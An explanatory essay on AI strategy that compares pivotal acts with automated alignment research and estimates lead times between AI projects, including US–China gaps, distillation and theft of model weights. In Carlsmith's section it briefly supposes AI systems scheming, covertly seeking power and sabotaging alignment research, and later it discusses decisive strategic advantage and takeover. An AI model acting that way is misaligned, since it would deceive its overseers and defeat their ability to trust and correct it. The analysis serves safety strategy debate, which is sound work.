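# How much lead time pivotal acts and automated alignment research need

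## The two plans and what each must do before a rival catches up

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems do what their developers intend, even when the systems are more capable than the people supervising them. Two proposals address what a project should do with the first powerful AI it manages to align. One is a pivotal act, which means using the AI to stop everyone else from building a catastrophic one. The other is automated alignment research, which means using the AI to work on making later, more capable systems safe. Both take time, and competition between AI companies and between states limits how much is available.

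Both plans respond to the worry that someone may build an AI more capable than people before anyone knows how to make it safe. Even if one project is careful, a careless one can build the same kind of system a little later. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, described this as a time limit in *AGI Ruin* (2022). GPUs, the processors used to train AI, are everywhere, and researchers keep improving algorithms and publishing them. Actors with less and less computing power therefore become able to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. He wrote that two years after the leading actor can destroy the world, five others will be able to. If all the powerful actors held back together, they would postpone the limit, but only a complete halt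 to progress in hardware and software would lift it. He gave no derivation for the two years or the five actors, but the argument would still hold with other numbers, as long as rivals do arrive and at least one of them is careless.

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) uses "superintelligence" to mean AI much smarter than humans, a far higher level than AGI. Takeoff is the transition from AI of about human ability to AI far beyond it, and it is called fast or slow depending on how much calendar time it takes. *The Problem*, an overview of the dangers of smarter-than-human AI, gives a reason to expect that AI won't stay long at the level of the best human scientists. A developer who wants ten times the computing power can sometimes just connect ten times as many GPUs, whereas the width of the birth canal limited the evolution of larger human brains. In *Where I agree and disagree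 with Eliezer* (2022), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano expected that the transition from AI with a large impact to an unrecognizably transformed world would more likely take years than decades, with a real chance of months.

### The pivotal act

The term "pivotal act" comes from Yudkowsky's *Pivotal act*, an entry on the alignment theory reference site Arbital, which defines pivotal acts as "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later". An act qualifies if it ensures a good outcome or drastically raises the chance of one. Until late 2021, the term also covered events that ensured a bad outcome, such as the release of a superintelligence that kills everyone.

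Yudkowsky kept the definition narrow because he expected people to stretch it, since they can argue that almost any project has some remote bearing on the fate of the world. He illustrated the definition with a deck of cards that is dealt until an ace turns up. The aces are superintelligences, red for good and black for bad. A card that changes the remaining aces from 10% red to 90% red is pivotal. A card that raises the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% is highly desirable but not pivotal. A card that slows the dealing by 1% is not pivotal either, so a small delay to AI progress falls well short of the definition.

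Arbital does not count curing cancer, proving the Riemann hypothesis or making a billion dollars on the stock market as pivotal acts. A unified world government that closely monitors dangerous technologies is a borderline case. Candidates that would qualify include AI systems, limited to particular tasks, that prevent hostile superintelligences from arising, or that copy human minds into computers and run them fast. In one example, fifty uploaded researchers run at 10,000 times normal speed, so each does about 27 years of work per calendar day. They might still fail to solve alignment, but they would no longer be working at the same speed as the rest of the world, and Arbital counts that change as pivotal in itself.

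In arguments about competition, "pivotal act" usually has a narrower sense. It means an action, taken with the help of a first powerful AI, that stops others from building a catastrophic AI for a long time. The stock example is "burn all GPUs". In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky said that he did not advocate doing this. He offered it as a mild overestimate of how much power an adequate act would need. He wanted an example he could disown, because every real candidate he knew of was too controversial for polite discussion. The example also serves as a test of whether an alignment proposal could align a system able to shut down every GPU in the world. He argued that many proposals cover only systems too weak to do that.

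He went further and claimed that no weak pivotal act exists, meaning one that an AI too weak to be dangerous could perform. People could already perform any act that needs only human abilities, and an AI with the abilities they lack would be strong enough to do great harm if its alignment failed. The claim rests on this general argument and a failed search for such an act, and a single good counterexample would refute it. If the claim holds, a project cannot save time by choosing an easy act, because it must first align an inherently dangerous system.

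MIRI (2017) had already placed such an act in a longer sequence by working backwards from a good future. In that sequence, humanity needs a stable period in which to decide about the long run without haste. Before that, someone has to end the "acute risk period", the years in which AGI could cause an existential catastrophe. MIRI thought the most likely way to end it was with a technology developed using a minimal aligned AGI, a system with only the capabilities the task requires, since each further capability makes alignment harder. The project that builds this AGI needs tight security, trustworthy command and enough lead time to spend substantial time on safety. Lead time here means the calendar time the nearest rival needs to reach the leading project's current level.

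### Automated alignment research

Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, proposed a plan that requires much less of the first aligned AI. He published it in March 2022 in his newsletter, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. The plan borrows the idea of a minimal viable product, the simplest version of a product that is already useful. For alignment, this is an AI system aligned well enough to speed up the research that will align more capable systems. People may be unable to find a complete solution to alignment by themselves, but they don't need one to build this first system.

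Leike gave several reasons why a system no smarter than the best human experts could be enough. Machines work faster than people and can try many ideas in parallel. Judging a research idea is often easier than having it, so people could pick the best out of a hundred or a million suggestions. The field had more promising projects than researchers to pursue them, and automation would let an organization turn computing power into research. The system would not need to be fully aligned, since alignment research requires neither access to the open internet nor an AI that reveals everything it knows. Leike also saw a serious drawback. Alignment experiments look much like other machine-learning research day to day, so an AI that can do alignment research can probably speed up machine-learning research in general and bring dangerous systems sooner.

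The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, defined the standard more exactly as AI labour that safely performs all the cognitive tasks of alignment research at or above the level of top human experts. He compared this route with one on which people do all the research themselves. Building such a researcher is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, so if people could build the superintelligence without AI help, they could build the researcher too. But they may be able to build the researcher even if they couldn't build the superintelligence without its help, so the automated route may work where the human-only route fails.

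Carlsmith listed three ways the plan could fail before the problem is solved. People may be unable to tell good alignment research from bad, especially where no experiment or proof can check it. The AI systems may scheme, covertly pursuing power and sabotaging or withholding the research. Or the research may get too little data, computing power, staff or time. A project could therefore build a trustworthy AI researcher and still run out of time to use it. Carlsmith called such practical failures extremely serious and had no clever remedy beyond doing the work and making the time.

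Handoff is the point at which humans let AI systems run safety research and build their successors. For safety research, Carlsmith defines it as the point where humans no longer play a meaningful part in ensuring safety or quality. People can automate research without going that far. For example, they can let an automated process run, examine its results as they appear and intervene only when they find a problem. How much checking to keep depends partly on time, because extra checking may cause a project to fall behind a rival that does less.

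### From one aim to the other

For some years, only a small circle around MIRI discussed pivotal acts. *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* says its author began to hear the term discussed only in 2020 and saw it spread when MIRI published a series of debates in 2021, mostly among people who picked up the meaning from context and never read the definition. The rival idea was already present in those debates. In an argument with Yudkowsky about how hard alignment is, the AI researcher Richard Ngo agreed that aligning arbitrarily capable AI seemed very difficult for humans, but he was not confident that humans would have to face the problem in that full form.

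The two aims came into open conflict in June 2022, when Christiano replied to *AGI Ruin* within weeks of its publication and called the idea of an AI-enabled pivotal act misguided. He argued that aligned AI systems could shorten the dangerous period by advancing alignment research, demonstrating the risk convincingly and taking up resources that an unaligned AI might otherwise use to grow. No single contribution would have to be decisive. He also objected that a company powerful enough to restrict the world's computers by force could dictate a new world order, and that existing states would rightly see it as a threat to their existence.

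Much of this disagreement is about which abilities AI will gain first. Christiano expected AI to become useful for alignment well before it becomes catastrophically dangerous. He argued that by the time AI systems can double the pace of AI research, they should also be able to greatly speed up alignment research. Yudkowsky expected many of the problems that matter to stay hidden until systems are already dangerous, so the earlier, safer systems would be working on the wrong problems. Neither had measurements in 2022, and Christiano said his list of disagreements was mostly stated without argument.

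Andrew Critch (2022), in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, argued against even intending to carry out a pivotal act. He argued that if a laboratory were known to be planning to burn other people's GPUs, its frightened competitors would hurry, which would shorten the lead the plan depends on. He preferred a "pivotal process", in which many states and companies each carry out part of a protective change, such as a worldwide network of devices that shut down computers running rogue AI. Yudkowsky replied in a comment that this sounded milder only because it was vague, and asked who would monitor every computer in the world and what would happen to countries that refused. This is a strong objection to Critch's example, but it doesn't answer his point about frightened competitors.

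Critch also observed that no successful AGI laboratory was then oriented towards carrying out a pivotal act, at least not alone. Alignment theorists had urged developers to pursue a pivotal act, but the aim OpenAI published was research. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), published that August, sets the goal of building an aligned AI system that can help solve all other alignment problems. In July 2023 the company created a team for this purpose, which Leike led with OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then and described the target as a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". The company would run that researcher on vast amounts of computing power to align superintelligence step by step. To be able to trust the researcher, the team planned to develop a scalable training method, search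 the resulting model for bad behaviour, and deliberately train misaligned models to see whether its tests caught them. AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview, presents the plan in the same two stages, first a trustworthy researcher and then the rest of the problem.

OpenAI gave itself four years, until July 2027. In its announcement, it said that superintelligence could arrive within the decade but did not mention any competitor. MIRI had lost confidence that technical work would succeed in time, and in 2023 its main objective became an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI.

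### Two deadlines

A project that plans a pivotal act must finish it before anyone else has a dangerous system running, because a partly completed act protects nobody. In that time, the project must build a system strong enough for the act, align it, become confident that the alignment holds, and carry out the act.

A project that plans to automate alignment research has to complete a body of research before dangerous successors arrive. It has from the first AI systems that can do useful alignment research until the first successors too dangerous to build with the methods then known, a period that may be called the safe window. Those successors can come from the project itself. Carlsmith describes two feedback loops, in which better AI speeds up AI development and safety work respectively. His most frightening scenarios are those in which fast AI labour drives AI development while safety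 work still depends on slow, scarce humans. The project can hold back its own next system but not a rival's, so competition sets a deadline here too, though less directly. Unfinished research can still be useful. It may make the next system safer, and OpenAI said that it meant to share its results broadly.

The plans also depend on each other. No project can perform a pivotal act with an AI it has not aligned, so some alignment research has to come first. A careful project can use finished research to build safely, but the research does not compel a careless project to do the same. Christiano thought that many aligned systems working in the world would leave an unaligned one little room to grow, but Yudkowsky thought that if a project only made its own AI safe, somebody else would destroy the world six months later.

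## What lead time is, how it is measured and how it is spent

If the leading project has a certain system in May and its nearest rival will have an equally capable one in September, the lead time is four months, regardless of what the leader builds in between. Lead time depends heavily on which projects count as rivals. A single company has to count competitors in its own city, while a government that could direct every AI company in its country would only have to count foreign projects.

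The commentator scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes forward-looking from backward-looking gaps. The forward-looking gap is the time the follower still needs to match today's best system, which is lead time as defined above. The backward-looking gap is the time since the leader matched the follower's current level. Nearly all published estimates are of the backward-looking gap, because it can be measured from past results alone, whereas the forward-looking gap must be forecast.

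The two agree only if the follower moves as fast as the leader did. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, combines over 50 benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). scaling01 estimates that in mid-2026 the US company Anthropic was gaining 18.1 points a year on this index, even leaving out its strongest model, and the Chinese company Moonshot was gaining 13.8. At those rates, Anthropic takes a little over five months to gain 8 points and Moonshot takes seven.

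### Scores, computing power and months

News reports often give the gap between American and Chinese AI as a percentage of benchmark scores. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3%. These percentages don't measure lead time, because once both countries' models answer most questions on a test correctly, their scores must be close, however long one country took to follow the other.

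Converting a gap in points to months requires knowing when the leader had the follower's score. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives a formula for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. If such a model comes out on date D with score S, and T is the earliest date on which any proprietary model scored at least S, the lag is D − T. In June 2026, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of difficult tests. That matched a GPT-5.4 model that OpenAI had released 3.4 months earlier. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60, so the lag was 3.4 months when the gap was nine points.

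The United States has roughly 16 times as much computing power for AI as China, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, yet the best Chinese models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an estimate by IFP, a US think tank, that an advantage of this size should by itself produce a lead of about 13 months. If the lead grows in proportion to the number of doublings in computing power, each of the four doublings in a factor of 16 adds a little over three months. A leader that gave up half its chips would then lose about three months of its lead and keep about ten.

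People also count electricity, talent and data as leads. Zilan Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* examines these claims for China. China generates about twice as much electricity as the US, for example, but it is short of advanced chips, and Qian argues that cheap power cannot replace them. An advantage in one input gives a project extra months only if a lack of that input was holding the project back.

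### Releases and unreleased systems

Outsiders can usually date a system only by its release, but a company can use the system as soon as it works, which may be months earlier. The gap between two companies' releases therefore equals the leader's true lead only if both companies held their systems for the same time before release. Otherwise, the true lead is the gap plus the time the leader held its system, minus the time the rival held its own. For example, if the rival releases five months after the leader, and the leader held its system for three months and the rival for one, the true lead is seven months.

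Anthropic's staff could use a model called Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it on 7 April. scaling01, who collected these dates, cautions that the February version may have differed from the final one. ChinaTalk adds about two months to the measured American lead because OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their best models internal for months, while there is evidence that Chinese companies rush to release theirs. The two-month figure is the writer's personal estimate, which nobody outside the companies can check.

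Release dates can also lead a leader to overestimate its lead, because a state laboratory that publishes nothing would not appear in any public series. If American companies begin to hold models back for longer, Chinese releases will seem to catch up even though the gap between the laboratories is the same. scaling01 thinks this is the most likely explanation for the apparent Chinese catch-up of July 2026.

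A project that planned a pivotal act would care about the unreleased lead, since it could use its system without selling it. Both leads matter for automated alignment research, because the research can begin on an internal system but public releases help rivals build their own systems.

### Spending a lead

A leader spends its lead by slowing or halting capability work and doing safety work while rivals catch up. In the simplest case, each month of halting shortens the lead by a month, so a leader four months ahead that halts for three months ends up one month ahead. It could instead work at half speed for six months, which would reduce the lead by the same three months but spread the safety work over a longer period.

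Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, applied the same arithmetic to countries in an essay on slowing AI development. Qian quotes him as saying that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead those in authoritarian states, above all China. If they slowed by more than that, projects that had not slowed would pull ahead. Qian asked people in Washington how large the lead would need to be to start spending it, and no one seemed to have a clear answer.

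A halt shortens the lead by its full length only if the rival makes all its progress by itself. Suppose instead that half of the rival's progress comes from work the leader publishes or fails to protect. When the leader halts, the rival moves at half its former speed. A three-month halt then shortens the lead by a month and a half, so a leader who was four months ahead keeps two and a half. In general, the remaining lead is L − (1 − s)h, where L is the original lead, h is the length of the halt and s is the share of the rival's progress that depends on new work by the leader. If s is 1, the rival only copies and can never overtake the leader during a halt.

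A halt by the leader may not slow a rival right away. A rival four months behind may still be learning from papers and products that the leader put out over those four months. If that material lasts the rival through the three-month halt, the rival doesn't slow down and the leader loses the full three months of lead. To lose less lead than the length of the halt, the leader would have to stop the flow of information well before it stopped its own work, or the halt would have to be long.

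Copying still doesn't help the leader overall, because it shortens the lead in the first place. IFP puts the lead at 13 months without copying and 6.5 months with it. Suppose that copying also supplies half of the rival's progress. After a six-month halt, a leader that isn't copied has seven months of lead left. A leader that is copied loses only three months, because its rival moves at half speed with nothing new to copy, but it has only 3.5 months left.

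### Leakage and theft

According to ChinaTalk, Chinese companies progress faster by following American ones. They use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. They also adopt efficiency gains that American companies have already proven, and buy training data and practice environments once these are a few months old and much cheaper. They pick up other ideas through spies, blog posts and conversations at parties. IFP estimates that distillation alone recovers about 6.5 of the 13 months, based on scarce evidence such as DeepSeek's published experiments with distilling its R1 model. ChinaTalk suspects that all the channels together save somewhat more time, and estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow the US.

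ChinaTalk reports that Anthropic counted about 16 million exchanges with its models in one set of Chinese distillation campaigns, about 13 million of them by MiniMax, and that a later campaign by Alibaba ran to 151 million. Both efforts concentrated on software work, which also speeds up AI research. American companies have begun to hide their models' reasoning and block suspicious accounts. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that this has cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%, though it expects attackers to find ways around its defences. But when a model edits files and runs tests on a customer's computer, each of its actions is still visible, and a copier can train on those actions without seeing any reasoning.

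Theft of the finished model is much worse than any of this. A large language model consists of its weights, the numbers set during training, so a rival that copies the file almost eliminates the leader's lead in capability at once, however many months it was. The leader may keep some advantage, because its staff know how to build the next model and it can run more copies if it has more chips. But neither helps much if a single running copy is dangerous. The thief gets the model as it is on the day of the theft, when the leader may still be working to make it safe. Halting doesn't protect against this, because thieves can still steal a finished model from the company's servers during a three-month pause.

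A lead therefore depends on the leader's security. The published estimates all measure the lag between models that companies built, through any mix of invention and copying, and none includes the chance that a rival will steal the leader's next model.

### Leads between companies

Epoch AI tracks which model has the highest score on its index and how long it stays there. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days from its release in March 2023, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Claude 3 Opus was the first of 17 models that led between then and June 2026. Their median time in the lead was about seven weeks, and the longest was 98 days, by OpenAI's o1.

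The seven-week figure measures how long a single model leads. A company can lead for longer, because it may replace its own model. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days in 2024 before o1 replaced it, so OpenAI led for more than six months without a break. Epoch also counts any rise in the score as a change of leader, even if the rise is well within the margin of error. If it counted only significant differences, several tenures would be moderately longer.

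Individual releases suggest that the leading American companies are close together. GPT-5.5 Pro reached 161.3 points on 23 April 2026, and Claude Fable 5 reached 161.0 on 9 June, less than seven weeks later. It is unclear whether OpenAI or Anthropic reached this level first. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview 16 days before GPT-5.5 Pro came out. Epoch's index has no score for Mythos Preview, but scaling01 converted Anthropic's own figures to a score of about 161. If that estimate is right, Anthropic was first, and its employees may have had Mythos Preview two months before OpenAI's customers had GPT-5.5 Pro. OpenAI may also have had GPT-5.5 Pro internally for some time before releasing it.

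The public record, then, supports a lead of weeks for one company acting alone, but it can't exclude a longer one. A company about to finish a decisive system would have good reasons to keep quiet about it, and the series would show nothing unusual until afterwards.

### How far open-weight models trail

The lag of open-weight models shows how soon a capability reaches everybody, including careless actors. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that this lag was four months on average. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it counted the days since the best model of any kind was last not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The test was lenient, because the open model counted as caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the resampled versions of the data. If Epoch required a strictly higher score, the lag would be six months. An earlier Epoch study found an average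 of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested hacking ability directly. In its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the summer of 2026, recent open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. It tested the models on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and on simulated corporate networks. One network requires a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as models released four months earlier. On the 32-step network, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests.

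Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a newer figure for the same field, dated 16 October 2026. GLM-5.3, then the best open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index, matched the scores of closed models from six to seven months earlier. This is at the upper end of AISI's range, so the narrowing that AISI saw may not have continued. But the two organizations use different tests, which could account for a difference of a month or two.

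Published scores may also understate how far open models lag behind closed ones. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public benchmarks with private ones that developers cannot prepare for, and found that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Some of the difference may come from outside companies running the open models badly. Epoch has the same worry about public tests, and adds that its index leaves out unreleased closed models.

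A defender can use these lags to estimate how long an existing capability will take to spread, but they are a poor guide to the next large jump. AISI warned that its result does not predict whether open models will match the advances of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which were among the largest it had seen. A developer of open models could also stop publishing them once they became dangerous, which would end the open-weight series without slowing the developer down.

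### China and the United States

Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, so estimates for China overlap with those above. Epoch AI found that since 2023 Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months. Every model at the top of its index in that time came from the US. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) used its own set of benchmarks in five domains and estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind in the spring of 2026.

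In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 seemed to contradict these figures. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat the newest American models in tests of front-end coding. According to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S. to couple of weeks*, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had caught up.

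Estimates of how far Kimi K3 was behind varied widely between tests. On the Artificial Analysis index, which leans towards short coding tasks and work as an agent, scaling01 calculated that it was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind. On a preliminary version of Epoch's index, it was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. It trailed a seven-month-old OpenAI model in advanced mathematics. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly below the most recent frontier models in hacking. Fedasiuk's conclusion holds for some kinds of coding, but the evidence is against it for general ability.

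scaling01 also made one of the few forward-looking estimates. It asked when a Chinese model would reach the level of Mythos Preview, and the trends of Moonshot and Z.ai gave 8.6 and 8.8 months after Mythos Preview's announcement. The trend for China's best models as a group gave 11 months. All three are longer than the backward-looking gap, because American models were improving faster. They depend on straight trend lines and on a converted score for Mythos Preview, so the second digit means little, but they are closer to the definition of lead time than any of the other figures.

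By late 2026 the gap appeared to be growing. In November, Tom's Hardware reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that it could widen from between three and six months to about nine. The US had tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies through data centres elsewhere in Asia, and American companies had made distillation harder. The best Chinese model then scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, compared with 65 for Claude Fable 5.2, though recent changes to the index account for part of that difference. The nine-month figure is a projection. The latest measurement, from Epoch in October, was six to seven months and covered only hacking.

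Six to nine months is thus a fair estimate of America's lead over China at the end of 2026, with perhaps two more months if American companies hold their models back longer. No single American company has that lead over its nearest rival, so the lead would be usable only if the companies slowed down together or the government made them. The estimate also describes a period in which China could learn from American products. If companies stopped making those products public as the decisive systems approached, the lead might grow towards IFP's 13 months, but one successful theft could remove most of it.

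### Earlier technology races

Data on lead times in AI cover only a few years and don't include the period when a lead would matter most, so earlier technology races are a useful comparison. In chapter 5 of *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed six races for strategically important technologies, with the year in which each country first had them. The United States and the Soviet Union were the first two countries in all six, including the races for intercontinental missiles and for missiles with several warheads. For the other four, the dates of specific events give the lags more precisely.

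| Technology | First | Second | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 4 years |
| Fusion bomb | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, August 1953 | 9 months |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, October 1957 | United States, January 1958 | 4 months |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, April 1961 | United States, May 1961 | 3 weeks |

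Like the lags for Kimi K3, these lags depend on what counts as the same achievement. The Soviet device of August 1953 used fusion fuel but was much weaker than the American one. The Soviet Union first tested a two-stage bomb in November 1955, three years after the American test. Alan Shepard's flight in May 1961 came three weeks after Yuri Gagarin's, but it lasted fifteen minutes and didn't enter orbit. An American first orbited the Earth ten months after Gagarin.

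The fission bomb also shows that the effect of theft depends on the technology. Soviet spies obtained the American plutonium design, and the first Soviet bomb closely copied it, but the Soviet Union still took years to build reactors and produce the plutonium. A country that stole the weights of an AI model would need only enough chips to run it, and it might have those already.

These races make it plausible that a determined rival backed by a large state will follow within months, though it may occasionally take years. They don't support much more than that, because there are only six of them and in each the same two governments came first and second, with public money and military secrecy. AI companies sell their systems to the public, hire each other's staff and train on each other's outputs, so their leads may well be shorter than those of the Cold War. On the other hand, an AI system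 can help its makers design the next one, as a bomb or satellite could not, and this could lengthen their lead.

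## How much lead a pivotal act needs

A plan for a pivotal act requires one project to be ahead of everyone else and able to make a limited AI, meaning one built for a single task, safe enough to use. That AI has to be strong enough for the act, and the project has to complete the act before the nearest careless rival has a dangerous system. A longer lead helps if the project is slow to make its AI safe, but not if the project can't name an act worth performing.

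The time requirement is simple to state. Suppose that by cutting every corner the leader could have a strong enough system on 1 January, and that its nearest rival, also cutting every corner, will have one on 1 July. The lead is six months. The leader decides to build safely, which takes three months longer, and then needs one month to carry out the act. It finishes on 1 May, with two months to spare. Those three extra months are the safety delay, the additional calendar time a project needs to build a system safely rather than as fast as possible. In general, the plan needs

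D + A ≤ L

where D is the safety delay, A is the time the act takes and L is the lead.

Only careless rivals count towards L, because a careful rival also has a safety delay. The formula also treats a system that can perform the act and one that can cause a catastrophe as equally hard to build. If causing a catastrophe takes less ability than preventing everyone else from causing one, a rival becomes dangerous before it matches the leader, and the usable lead is shorter than L.

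### The safety delay

*Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* (Yudkowsky, 2017) compares two imaginary projects with the same ideas and similar computing power. One takes every possible shortcut and produces an unaligned superintelligence. The other hurries where it can but takes enough care to keep its chance of success above 25%. Yudkowsky proposed that the careful project would normally need "at least 50% longer serial time" or two years longer, whichever is less. Serial time is the time taken by steps that must follow one another, so hiring more people doesn't shorten it.

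The estimate is that the safety delay D is at least 0.5T or 2 years, whichever is smaller, where T is the corner-cutting project's build time in years. If that build takes two years, safety adds at least one more, so a project with a four-month lead would finish at least eight months after the corner-cutting project and would still have to carry out the act. A four-month lead can cover the safety delay only if the corner-cutting build takes eight months or less, and an eight-month build would use up the whole lead, leaving no time for the act.

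For a build of four years or more, Yudkowsky claimed a delay of at least two years, so the real delay could be five. The standard of success is also low, since a project meets it with a chance just above 25%. A project aiming for a 90% chance would presumably need longer.

Yudkowsky supported the estimate mostly with analogies from engineering. Engineers check a space probe extremely carefully because nobody can repair it after launch. NASA has written almost error-free software at about 100 times the usual cost per line. Surgeons take longer to operate on people than they would on equally complex large plants if they were allowed to kill a tenth of the plants. These examples make some delay very likely, but they don't establish the 50% figure, because the NASA example measures cost, not time, and he gave no measured times for the others.

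He also listed ways a careful AI project would lose time. It would have to build tools for inspecting the AI, perhaps including a separate AI trained on different data to look for problems. People would have to approve important steps, so the system could run only as fast as they could review them. Before using the AI, the staff would question it at length about what effects it expected its actions to have. When something surprising happened, they would stop and find out why, whereas a less careful team would patch the fault and carry on. Since nobody knows which part of a new system will fail, the project would have to strengthen every part.

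Some of the list is out of date. Yudkowsky imagined engineers assembling an AI from components and keeping large neural networks out of the ones they most needed to trust. Companies now train one large network and do much of the safety work on it afterwards. If that is enough, the delay could be well under 50%. But if a safe system needs a different design, the delay could be far longer, because the careful project would have to start again with methods nobody has made work at scale.

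The delay also depends on what counts as the build. A company that already has a nearly sufficient model may need only six more months to train the next one, and a delay of half that is three months. If the build includes all the research leading up to the decisive system, it takes years, and the delay reaches the two-year figure. Yudkowsky was comparing whole development paths, so the longer reading is closer to what he meant. But two projects that have shared most of their path, as today's companies have through published research and public products, differ only over the last part.

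### The deadline and the act

In *AGI Ruin*, the rival is usually Facebook AI Research, Meta's AI laboratory, which destroys the world six months after the leader could have done so. Yudkowsky chose it because its leaders openly dismissed concerns about safety. The six months are illustrative, and elsewhere in the list he wrote of one year, two years and "six months or three years". If the rival is six months behind and safety adds half to the time a corner-cutting build would take, that build must take less than a year, and the pivotal act has to fit into the time left.

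Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how long a pivotal act would take. In the usual example, burning all GPUs, the AI would have to design microscopic machines, produce them, and have them find and destroy chips all over the world. The project couldn't rehearse this because, as Yudkowsky pointed out, people would notice the first failed try. He compared an AI doing something this large to a nuclear core, which stays safe only while its operators maintain the right conditions. The project would therefore need its safety measures to keep working throughout the act, and checking them would add to A as well as to D.

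Other acts would depend less on the deadline. In Arbital's example of uploaded researchers, the project doesn't have to stop its rivals at once. If it finishes the uploading with 30 days of lead left, each researcher has about 820 subjective years to think. The advantage would be smaller in practice, because experiments on real computers would still run at ordinary speed, and the researchers would eventually have to do something about the rivals. The project would also have to develop the uploading technology first, which could take most of the lead.

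### Why a weak system would not do

A project could avoid most of the safety delay if a weak AI could perform a pivotal act, so the lead it needs depends heavily on whether Yudkowsky is right that no weak pivotal act exists. His example of a weak act was deploying GPT-4 on Twitter to supply scientifically literate arguments. He thought this might improve public debate but would not stop Facebook AI Research six months later, or an open-source group six months after that.

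He also argued that developers can make an AI reliable at a task by letting it practise millions of times where failure does little harm, but he knew of no pivotal act that an AI could learn this way and then perform in the world. A project would have to train its system on safe tasks and trust its good behaviour to carry over to a very different, dangerous one. This makes the safety delay longer and harder to estimate, because the most important test is the act itself.

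Christiano disputed this in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He expected early powerful systems to take on large technical projects by combining skills learned on smaller tasks, where feedback is quick, and at first to do so working with many people. No single system would have to make the leap that Yudkowsky described. If Christiano is right, a project could check much of the work piece by piece, and the delay would be shorter.

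The argument that people could already do anything a weak AI could do also has a gap, because a task can require more skilled workers than anyone can hire. A million copies of an AI with ordinary professional skills could inspect the world's software for weaknesses, or watch every large data centre, on a scale no organization can afford today. This doesn't refute Yudkowsky, since nobody has shown that such work would stop a determined state, and a million capable AIs acting together may not be weak in his sense. But it is a reason to look for pivotal acts among tasks that are too large for people, as well as those that are too difficult.

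### Whether a short lead is decisive

Even a project that meets the deadline may be too weak to overcome resistance. Stopping every other project against its will takes something close to a decisive strategic advantage, a superiority large enough for one actor to override all others. Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that a lead of months could be enough. If takeoff takes less time than the gap between the leader and the runner-up, the leader has a superintelligence before the runner-up begins its own takeoff. The leader could then prevent anyone else from building one and form a "singleton", Bostrom's word for a single decision-making authority at the top of the world order.

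In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner makes a similar claim about states. He expects superintelligence to give its owner a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons. But the United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years and didn't use them to stop the Soviet Union from building its own. A government with an overwhelming weapon can still be unwilling to use it for a pivotal act, or doubt that it would work.

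Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, gave the main reason to doubt that a short lead would be decisive. A slightly worse version of something is usually easier to make than the thing itself, so somebody will have a slightly worse AGI before anyone has the real one. That earlier system would already transform the economy and give its owners almost as much military power as the real one would. The leader would then face rivals with strong AI instead of unaided humans. Christiano made the same point about nanotechnology in his reply to Yudkowsky. He argued that by the time an AI can use nanotechnology to overpower people easily, slightly weaker systems will either have caused a disaster by more mundane means or have greatly advanced human science.

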